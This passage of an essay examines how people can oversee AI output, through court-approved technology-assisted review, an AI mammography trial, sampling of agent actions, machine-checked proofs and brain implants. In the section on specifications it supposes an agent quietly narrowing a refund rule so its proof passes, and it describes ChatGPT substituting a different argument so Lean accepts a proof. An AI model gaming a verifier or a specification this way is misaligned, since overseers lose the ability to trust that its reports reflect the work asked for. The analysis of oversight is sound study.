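An American court first approved this kind of review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case with more than three million emails. Both sides accepted the technology in principle but disagreed about how to use it. Judge Andrew Peck allowed it, citing the amount of material, the cost, the openness of the proposed process and his view that computer-assisted review was better than the alternatives. The company wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked emails. Peck would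 not fix that number in advance, because the right place to stop depended on what the review found.

Peck relied heavily on Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study, in which they thank him for comments on a draft. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a party use the technology if it wanted to. He added that courts should not hold the technology to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review.

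Peck would not force parties to use technology-assisted review, however. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use it instead of keywords. Peck thought she was probably right that it would work better, but he ruled that the city could choose its own method because the law required a reasonable and proportionate search, not the best available one.

One enthusiastic judge wrote all three decisions, but other courts reached similar conclusions. In 2016, the US Tax Court rejected a complaint that a party's computer-assisted search had missed relevant documents. It held that the rules did not require a perfect response. The same year, in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*, the High Court in London approved the method for about 3.1 million documents. Master Matthews noted that having people read them all would cost several million pounds, and he found no evidence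 that the software would be less accurate.

These courts did not require anyone to read or understand every document, which is strong evidence against the strict version of premise 2, that someone must understand each output before approving it. A lawyer was still responsible for the search as a whole, and the other side could challenge the result.

A generative language model can classify documents by following a written description of what is relevant, without learning from thousands of labelled examples. An elusion test works the same way with either method, because it counts the relevant documents the search missed, regardless of how the machine classified them. But the result applies only to the search tested, so a team that changes the model or its instructions needs a new sample.

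The law on generative AI in document review is less settled, and some of the best-known rulings concern legal research instead. In June 2025, the High Court in London considered a case in which a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. In August 2025, a committee of the US federal courts published a draft rule for machine-generated evidence at trial and took comments until February 2026. Under the draft rule, such evidence would have to meet the reliability standard for expert witnesses when no expert presents it.

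The London ruling is stricter than the discovery cases because every citation in a legal argument has to be real, whereas a search that finds 80% of the relevant emails may be good enough for a fair trial.

### Mammograms

People usually never find out which documents a discovery search missed. In breast cancer screening, many missed cancers are found later, so researchers can test more directly whether it is safe to reduce human reading of mammograms.

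The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the second group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44% and increased cancers detected by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

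A higher detection rate could partly reflect cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

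| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% improvement in the first row could easily be due to chance. Each group had about 53,000 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so the rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. The 95% range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below a 20% increase, so the trial narrowly met its goal. The improvement in detection was statistically significant.

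ICT&health's headline overstates what the trial showed. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues report this as a descriptive result, not a tested one.

The trial is better evidence than any of the discovery studies because the women were randomly assigned and later diagnoses provided an independent check. But it tested a more cautious design in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI system could not have cut the reading by more than half. If engineers reviewed code in the same way, a team with two reviewers for each change could save nearly half its review time, but the engineer at the online shop would save none because she works alone.

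### Sampling an AI system's work

An investigator with too many agent transcripts to read could use the lawyers' procedure. A model would pick out suspicious passages for people to examine, and people would also read a random sample of the rest to check whether the model was missing a lot.

It would show much less about rare faults. Suppose a share p of the items are faulty. The chance that a random sample of n items contains no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, which is approximately

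p = 3 / n.

If the lawyers had found nothing relevant among their 2,400 documents, they could be 95% confident that they had missed no more than about 0.125% of the 850,000, or just over 1,000 documents. Missing that many would hardly matter in most lawsuits, but it would matter if they were unauthorized payments or deleted databases.

To show with the same confidence that fewer than one action in 100,000 is disastrous, a company would have to check 300,000 actions and find nothing wrong. At 50 an hour, that would take 6,000 hours. Even then, an agent that takes a million actions could cause as many as ten disasters. If exactly one of the million actions is disastrous, a sample of 2,400 has about a 0.24% chance of containing it.

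The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every fault she sees. If she recognizes only a share h of them, the limit rises to 3 / (n × h). For a reviewer who catches 60% of faults, the limit is 5 / n.

A clean sample also describes only the work it came from. Old emails don't change while lawyers search them, but an agent may behave differently after an update, on an unfamiliar task, or when someone deliberately gives it misleading instructions. A company that relied on last month's sample could miss a new kind of fault.

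Lawyers often read every document they plan to hand over, rather than a sample, because disclosing one privileged letter can damage a client's case. American courts can also order that a privileged document keep its protection if it is disclosed by mistake, which makes the mistake easier to undo. A company could likewise have a person examine every action it classifies as irreversible and only a sample of the rest, but the limit of 3 / n would still apply to any irreversible actions it had misclassified.

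To check the refund code, the engineer would do better to sample refunds than lines of code, because a line often makes sense only alongside others. Suppose the shop pays 10,000 refunds a month. She runs the new code on last month's orders without paying anyone, picks 300 of the results at random and spends two minutes checking each. That takes ten hours, as long as reading the code. If 2% of refunds go to expired vouchers, she is almost certain to see at least one of them, but she has only a 3% chance of seeing a single refund that is 100 times too large.

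A program could find that refund in seconds, without sampling, by comparing all 10,000 with what the customers paid.

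## Machine-checked proofs and what people must still read

A program can compare all 10,000 refunds with what the customers paid because each comparison takes one subtraction. A theorem about whole numbers usually covers infinitely many cases, so no program can go through them one by one. But a program can check a proof of the theorem if the proof spells out every step.

A proof like that is a certificate, which is information that lets someone confirm a claim with much less work than it took to establish. The factors 83 and 97 of 8,051 were a small example. In 2020, a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using as much computing as one processor core could do in about 2,700 years. Anyone with a laptop can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second and confirm the result without having to trust the team.

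### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same test whether a professor or an AI system wrote the step.

If the kernel accepts the proof, a person can learn what it establishes by reading only the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, and the assumptions. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The formal version takes one line, and a reader can compare it with the English in a minute, however long the proof is.

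The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let a bogus proof through in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. People can guard against such bugs by checking a proof with several independently written kernels, though *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that an independent checker called Nanoda also accepted some invalid proofs. Once someone fixes a kernel, anyone can use it to recheck old proofs, which takes computer time rather than months of a referee's work.

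The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that a computer can rewrite any formal proof into a somewhat longer one that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen places. If a claim has no valid proof, the checker rejects any supposed proof of it at least half the time. With twenty independent tests, a bad claim would get through less than once in a million tries.

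A random sample of an ordinary proof would usually miss a single false line, just as the engineer's sample of 300 refunds would usually miss the one that is 100 times too large. The rewriting avoids this by spreading the effect of any error across much of the text. But it requires a complete formal proof, which the kernel can usually check in full. Even with the theorem, people still have to read the statement being proved.

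### From eleven years to thirty hours

Writing formal proofs used to take far more work than writing ordinary ones. Thomas Hales began the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, after referees could not certify his original proof. The project finished in 2014, and the paper describing the result has 22 authors. Checking one set of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

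In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced that they had proved the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor (it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Designing and writing seL4 took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including building tools. The team expected a second such proof to take about six person-years.

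AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to write machine-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026, generating about six billion tokens. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's companion report, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics and no code except the one-line statement of the goal. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic said in November that it could do the same work in 30 hours.

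A person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 43,000 hours to review the proof, or more than 20 years of full-time work. No one needs to do this, because the kernel has checked every line and a separate tool has confirmed that the theorem matches the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. The project found 96 minor errors in 47 papers. In the same month, a machine check confirmed Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott announced the proof in 2013, and it grew to more than 500 pages as he repaired it. In both cases, people had already worked on the proof for years, and the machine check gave them more reason to believe it.

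On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and he released about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organization that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. At that point there was no version that a person could read.

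Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that other people then shortened the code to 300,000 lines, and one version to 76,000, and that some leading mathematicians are starting to understand the argument. At 300 lines an hour, reading 300,000 lines would take 1,000 hours instead of 57,000, though heavily compressed code is probably slower to read. The certificate made shortening the proof safer, because anyone who did so could use the kernel to check whether it still worked.

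### Two hundred and eighteen definitions

In August 2026, OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten new results. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of the code a person would have to read to know what OpenAI had proved. The theorem statements and their definitions took up 55.6 kilobytes and the proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, so a person would have to read 0.263% of the total.

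But those few pages are hard to read. They contain 218 definitions written for the project, many of them for ideas that already have standard definitions. One result about the difficulty of a computing problem has 40, including its own version of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. If a definition is slightly wrong, the kernel will correctly verify a different theorem from the one intended. OpenAI's file describes the project as "agent-reviewed", which Kallel and El Louadi take to mean that no human expert had compared the definitions with the usual ones.

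One of the ten results is a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that for certain infinite groups, an algebra built from the group determines the group. The result's statement in Lean is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi think the right reader could read it in an afternoon. They think confirming that it means what Connes meant would take days, and few people know both the subject and Lean well enough to do it. Within a day of publication, a critic claimed that the groups in the proof fail a condition the conjecture requires. Four weeks later, mathematicians had not settled the dispute.

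The certificate should have helped more than it did. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the critic was disputing something the kernel had already checked, and a sceptic would do better to examine the other 21 definitions.

A change in the order of a few words can also alter a theorem. Hales's formal proof shows that inside a ball of radius r, the density of a packing is at most

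π/√18 + c/r,

where c is a constant that can differ from one packing to the next. In 2017, a reader pointed out that the intended result needs one constant that works for every packing. The formal version is weaker, but as r grows, c/r shrinks to zero for each packing, so it still shows that no packing can beat a density of about 74% in the long run. In another theorem, the same slip could have made the result useless.

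Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can ever certify that a formal statement matches the informal question. To compare the two, a program would need a formal version of the question, and then somebody would have to check that version. They are right that a person has to judge at some point, but the judgement need not take long, and machines can help with it. AI audits of translated theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* caught such mismatches. Authors can also reduce the work by using Mathlib's definitions, which many people have already read.

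### A wrong argument with a valid certificate

People often publish a formal proof alongside a paper and treat it as evidence that the paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why that can be a mistake. They gave ChatGPT this theorem:

if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

They also gave it a faulty proof based on two false claims, that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative. At x = 0 the product is −1, but p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The theorem is still true, because the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1.

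When asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factorization, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation might wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound. An AI system that keeps revising its code until the kernel accepts it has a strong incentive to repair or replace a bad argument, because the kernel checks only whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the paper's argument.

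Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in a far more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth flow must stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a paper, with a Lean proof, claiming that solutions can "blow up" in finite time.

One step in the paper solves an equation in which a function F is given, and limits how large the solution N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be. The paper claims that

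size of N⁻¹F, up to m derivatives ≤ C × size of F, up to m + 4 derivatives.

The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives. Both proofs break F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and add up a bound for each wave. With four extra derivatives, the bounds shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, fast enough for the total to be finite. The Lean proof instead adds up a series that shrinks like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, so it needs a fifth extra derivative. Its result is weaker because it assumes more about F.

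In a second case, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using one quantity, while the Lean code uses a different argument to get a bound that involves two quantities. The bounds are hard to compare, so the code doesn't confirm the paper's version.

None of this shows that OpenAI's theorem is false. The functions in the first example have derivatives of every order, so requiring one more derivative may not matter, and the kernel accepted all the reasoning in the code. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in her work should check it herself.

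Checking that a whole book matches its formal version is harder still. In spring 2026, Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of verified Lean. One Lean user examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements and could not find an accurate formalization. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check the meaning of its translations.

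Default values can make such translations wrong. Suppose a text about the whole numbers from 0 upwards defines n as the smallest one for which x + y = n has no solution. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always work. Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation sets n to 0, and the proofs that follow use that value.

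Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a definition like this one refers to anything. This matters less in practice than it sounds, because the proof only rules out judging every possible text correctly, which no human reader could do either.

Better checkers may make it easier to see whether a formal proof follows the written one. Coquand (2026), in *Unit*, describes one that helps by reporting which definitions it had to unfold at each step. He concedes that the formal proof could still use a different argument even when the reports match. He adds that much of the complexity in today's proof assistants exists to save people typing, which matters less when a machine writes the proof.

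### Proof without understanding

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other people have read it, doubted it, simplified it and used it. They wrote that a long mechanical verification of a computer program never goes through that process because nobody can bear to read it.

DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in November 2026, after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. They write that "correctness is not comprehension" and that a verified proof nobody can read conveys one bit of information, verified or not verified. They challenge AI companies to send someone to an American Mathematical Society meeting to explain one important theorem of their choice and take questions.

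Their paper overstates its case in places. They say that for really interesting theorems, formal provers will always report failure, although the one for Fermat's Last Theorem had succeeded three months earlier. They also say that the use of an unreadable manuscript is "effectively zero", but a mathematician who has spent years trying to prove a statement would probably like to know that it is false, even if the proof is unreadable.

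Their main point has wide support. Bastounis and colleagues quote *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a September 2026 declaration initiated by 25 Fields medallists. It says that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground". After the Riemann announcement, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the question in mathematics is why something is true, "and this doesn't answer it at all". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects his comment and others, including Fields medallist James Maynard's view that the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

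Kevin Buzzard is more enthusiastic about the technology than most of these critics. He held a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic's agents did it in 11 days. He told Anthropic that such methods will remove errors from published work, reduce referees' workload and make it possible to check AI-written mathematics rigorously. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, and he later complained that AI companies are doing only one part of the job. Quanta Magazine reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had mixed feelings when a startup announced a proof of a conjecture he had helped formulate.

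Most of the disagreement is about what mathematics is for, and a better kernel wouldn't settle it. Anthropic itself says that a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can follow. Oversight raises the narrower question of whether a person must understand an output before anyone approves it (premise 2). As the Yang–Mills review suggested, that requirement is too strong for claims that people can state exactly and a kernel can check, though someone still has to understand the statement.

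### Outside mathematics

Even mathematicians have sometimes taken a long time to agree on exact statements. In 1750, Leonhard Euler claimed that every solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. This is true of a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but for a picture frame the sum is 0. DeMillo and Lipton use this example to show that people needed about a century of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula applied to.

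For software, the statement is a specification, a formal description of what the program should do. Specifications can be very short if the question is simple. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* says that automated provers run a billion times a day in the security controls for Amazon's cloud storage, answering questions in a limited logical language. The specification for seL4 is much longer. Its most abstract version has about 4,900 lines, and the program itself has 8,700 lines of C, so someone who reads only the specification still reads more than half as many lines.

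A proof about code also rests on assumptions about the world. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that no proof can establish how a physical machine will behave. The seL4 proof was still useful, because Klein and colleagues found 144 faults in seL4's C code while verifying it, after testing had found only 16.

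The engineer might try to replace her ten-hour review of the refund code with a proof of three rules:

1. The refunds to the card and the voucher add up to the price of the returned item.
2. No payment method gets back more than the customer paid with it.
3. Nothing goes to an expired voucher.

She can read these rules in seconds, and a proof would cover every possible order, including orders she wouldn't have thought to put in her table of refunds. But the rules conflict if a customer pays £100 entirely by voucher and returns a £50 item after the voucher has expired. Rule 1 requires that he get £50, rule 2 forbids refunding a card he didn't use, and rule 3 forbids refunding the expired voucher, so no program can satisfy all three.

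Trying to prove the rules would expose this conflict before any customer encountered it, which is an advantage over reading the code. Someone would still have to decide whether the shop should issue a new voucher, pay in cash or refuse the refund, and the engineer, the finance department and the customer may disagree. An agent told to deliver a verified program could also remove the conflict itself by limiting rule 1 to vouchers that are still valid. The kernel would accept the proof, and the customer would get nothing unless the engineer noticed that the rule had changed.

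She would also have to write rules for everything else she cares about, such as what happens when two returns arrive at once and whether the accounts department's monthly report still works. Nobody could write a complete specification for the agent's plan or its 6,000-word report, because whether a plan is wise or a summary is fair depends on judgements that people haven't reduced to rules. A machine could check the arithmetic in the agent's report, but she would still have to read the rest.

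## Whether a faster channel into the brain would help

An engineer overseeing an AI agent has to read much of what it writes, and a brain implant might let her take it in faster. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, said in 2018 that its long-term purpose was a high-bandwidth connection that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. He said that communicating through your fingers is "just too slow."

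Fortune (2024) reports Musk's prediction that AI will get "bored" waiting for people, who communicate at a few bits a second while computers communicate at trillions. In 2024 he suggested that implants might reach a million bits a second in about five years (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*). In a September 2026 interview, summarized in 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he put the human peak at about 100 bits a second and said that any technology that helps people communicate faster would improve the alignment between people and machines.

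Musk is mostly talking about output, the speed at which people can tell a machine what they want, but output speed isn't a reviewer's main problem. The engineer can approve or reject the pull request with one click, and she spends her ten hours working out which to do. When she has to tell the agent something, typing seldom holds her up. Typing "vouchers expire after a year" takes about six seconds at an average speed, so if she left it out of her instructions, she probably didn't think of it.

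### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that a faster connection to the brain would help very little, because people think slowly. They estimate that human perception, action and thought all run at about 10 bits a second. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so ten bits pick out one of about a thousand possibilities.

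Typing shows how they get the number. If the 26 letters and the space came in random order, each would carry almost five bits. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about one. Typists rely on this, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second, which gives

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

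Meister told The Transmitter that in the next second, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters. Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) describes a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, which works out at about four bits a second.

Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for many other activities, including these:

| Activity | Bits a second |
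|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

The best evidence in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" that slow muscles don't explain the low rates comes from solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The record holder studied his cube for 5.5 seconds, put on the blindfold, and solved it in about seven more. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 / 5.5 = 11.8 bits a second while looking at it. If his hands had been the main limit, he should have spent far longer turning the cube than studying it.

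The speaking figure comes from Coupé and colleagues (2019), who found that all 17 languages they studied convey about 39 bits a second, because languages spoken faster carry less information per syllable. Zheng and Meister point out that this method ignores much of the predictability of language, so the true rate is lower. If each character carries one bit, ordinary English narration conveys only 13 bits a second. The reading figure also looks high, because it assumes that every glance takes in seven to nine new letters. At Brysbaert's figure of 238 words a minute, with five characters a word and one bit a character, people read at about 20 bits a second.

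The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. Zheng and Meister say that some of their estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction. That hardly matters for their own question, which is why a person uses 10 bits a second when the senses take in about a billion. But the engineer needs to review only five times as fast to keep up with a nightly agent, and estimates this rough can't by themselves rule that out.

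The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second, 100 times the megabit a second that Musk hopes a brain implant will carry. A screen can therefore already deliver far more information through the eyes than an overseer can use, and an implant that delivered even more would not remove that limit. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's own brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could use a telephone instead of an implant.

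Nobody knows what causes the limit. Zheng and Meister trace much of it to the brain doing one thing at a time, as when even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, but they can't explain why billions of neurons should work that way. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can get around the limit. He may be right, but it is hard to be sure without knowing the mechanism.

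### What the figure leaves out

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argued in a 2025 reply that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information. Someone who trips and recovers, for example, makes many fast corrections without choosing any of them. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting such signals would give a "vastly higher" rate, but he called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection is therefore about movement and doesn't change the limit on comprehension.

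*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Matt Angle, accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits a second and says that more sensory input is unlikely to raise it. Angle's company, Paradromics, makes implants, so he has a commercial reason to reject the whole argument. He defends high-capacity implants on other grounds. One technical reason he gives is that an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to pick out one simple decision, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate that takes only a few bytes to send.

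His other argument is about experience. He imagines a fairground game in which a player sees a picture of a cat or a dog and throws a basketball into the left or right hoop. Each decision is only one bit, so a paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but most of the fun would be gone. The value of the experience is a good reason to build implants for people who want to see or move again, but not a reason to expect that an implant would help an engineer with working eyes understand code.

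A more relevant objection is that people may do much of their thinking unconsciously. Meister concedes in Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that the study covers mostly conscious processing, though he says he knows of no case where someone unconsciously learned or responded much faster than the limit.

Even if he is right, bits per second are a poor measure of understanding, because a few bits can call up a lot of stored knowledge. The chess players who looked at a board for five seconds are an example. A master who knows 50,000 patterns needs about 16 bits to identify one, so recognizing five takes 80 bits, or 16 a second. A beginner who remembers four separate pieces needs nearly ten bits to specify each piece and its square, or about 8 bits a second in total. By this crude count, the master takes in information twice as fast as the beginner but places four times as many pieces.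 Expertise or better notation can therefore greatly improve understanding even at a low bit rate. The low rate is a much stronger argument against the implant than against other tools.

### What implants do now

Implants that read signals from the brain and turn them into text or movement are still experimental. Zheng and Meister cite one that decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another that decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about five bits a second. Such implants can greatly help someone who can't speak or move, but both are slower than a good typist.

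By September 2025, 12 people with severe paralysis had received Neuralink's implant (Philenews, *Σχεδιάζει «μαζική» παραγωγή εγκεφαλικών εμφυτευμάτων το 2026, ο Έλον Μάσκ*). It let the first of them, Noland Arbaugh, move a cursor with his mind (Vance, *The Merge*). According to Łysoń (2026, *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*), the company has since collected more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings from its participants. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) reports that an AI model trained on these recordings made calibration several times quicker and cursor control faster than able-bodied people's.

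On 30 October 2026, Musk wrote that within a few years the data rate of Neuralink's brain implant would far exceed that of speech and typing. F-NEWS's *Musk verspricht Telepathie per Hirnchip* notes that this is a company forecast without peer-reviewed evidence. Neuralink expects about six participants in its speech trial, all with severe speech impairments. American regulators have not approved the device.

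All of these results concern output from the brain, and none shows that anyone understood a text faster or better. Some implants that send signals into the nervous system work well, such as cochlear implants for deaf people and brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease, but they restore hearing or control symptoms and don't speed up understanding. Retinal implants have done much worse. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work on these implants, every recipient was still legally blind.

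Faster output also creates a problem for oversight. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a brain may prepare a word or an action that the person then rejects, so a decoded signal counts as someone's decision only once they have confirmed it. The engineer may want to approve the refund code after reading the summary, then change her mind when she remembers the vouchers. An implant that acted on her first inclination would save a few seconds but skip her review.

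### The refund code, delivered instantly

Suppose engineers solve all these problems, and an implant puts the agent's report and code into the engineer's mind in no time. Her review now takes about 10.4 hours, ten for the code and 25 minutes for the report. Reading every word once accounts for about 2.5 of them. If the implant removes those and changes nothing else, she works

10.4 / (10.4 − 2.5) = 1.3

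times as fast. The answer depends on how much of a review is reading:

| Assumption | Review time | Time spent reading | Gain from instant delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lines an hour, everything read once | 10.4 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.3 times |
| Lines average five words instead of ten | 10.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.2 times |
| 200 lines an hour | 15.4 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.2 times |
| 500 lines an hour | 6.4 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.6 times |
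| Everything read twice | 10.4 hours | 5.0 hours | 1.9 times |

To make her five times as fast, the implant would have to remove 8.3 of the 10.4 hours. That is possible only if she now reads everything more than three times and spends about two hours on everything else. The row for reading twice overstates the implant's benefit, because people usually reread a line when they haven't understood it, and they would still have to work out what it means if the implant delivered it instantly.

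The same calculation can include typing time, to account for Musk's complaint about fingers. If the engineer writes 40 comments of 25 words each, typing them takes about 20 minutes. If both reading and typing were instant, she would work 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times for instant reading alone.

Measuring the review in bits leads to the same conclusion. The report and the code come to about 36,000 words, or 180,000 characters. At one bit a character, she takes in about five bits a second over the 10.4 hours, a quarter of the rate at which people read ordinary prose. Code may carry more or less than one bit a character, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that she spends most of the review thinking rather than reading.

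An instant channel into the brain would help more with work that is nearly all reading, such as searching emails for mentions of shredding. Software can already do much of that work without an implant.

### Perfect memory, borrowed understanding and a faster mind

The calculation assumes that the implant delivers the text faster but doesn't change how the engineer thinks about it. A more advanced implant might also give her perfect recall. She could then recite all 3,000 lines, including the rule that splits refunds between payment methods and the rule, in another file, that vouchers expire. But she might never have thought about the two rules together. The 3,000 lines form about 4.5 million pairs, and at one pair a second she would need 1,250 hours to consider them all. She would still rely on her expertise to pick out the few that matter.

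Perfect recall would still save her more than the reading time. Reviewers spend part of each hour searching for a definition or trying to remember what another file does, and she would no longer have to. It is hard to say how much time this would save, because the measured review rates don't separate searching from thinking. But she would still need a reason to recall the right line, and the rule for splitting refunds doesn't mention expiry.

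A more ambitious implant would write understanding directly into the brain. The engineer would wake up with a complete mental model of the new code and could say at once what it does with the order paid half by card and half by voucher. Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a physical skill such as playing the piano, because it depends on the learner's own hands and practice, but leaves open whether an implant could write abstract knowledge. This would be harder than copying a file, because the implant would probably have to fit the new ideas to the concepts each person already has, which vary between people. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between five and 13 measurably different meanings of a common noun such as "penguin" among 100 people.

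Suppose the procedure works, and the refund agent supplies the model. The engineer now understands the code by any ordinary test, but she understands it as the agent does. If the code has ten serious faults, four might be slips, where the code doesn't do what the agent intended, and six might come from the agent's false beliefs about the shop, such as the belief that vouchers never expire. Knowing what the agent intended could help her find the four slips. She would find the other six only if her own knowledge of the shop survived the procedure and she noticed that it conflicted with the agent's beliefs.

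When she reads the agent's written report, she knows whose claims she is reading and can doubt them, but a belief that an implant had written into her memory might feel like something she had always known. Premise 2 says that oversight requires a person to understand the output, and this case suggests that the person must also reach that understanding independently of the system she oversees. If the implant instead gave her a trusted colleague's understanding, the check would be real, but the colleague would first have had to do the ten hours of review.

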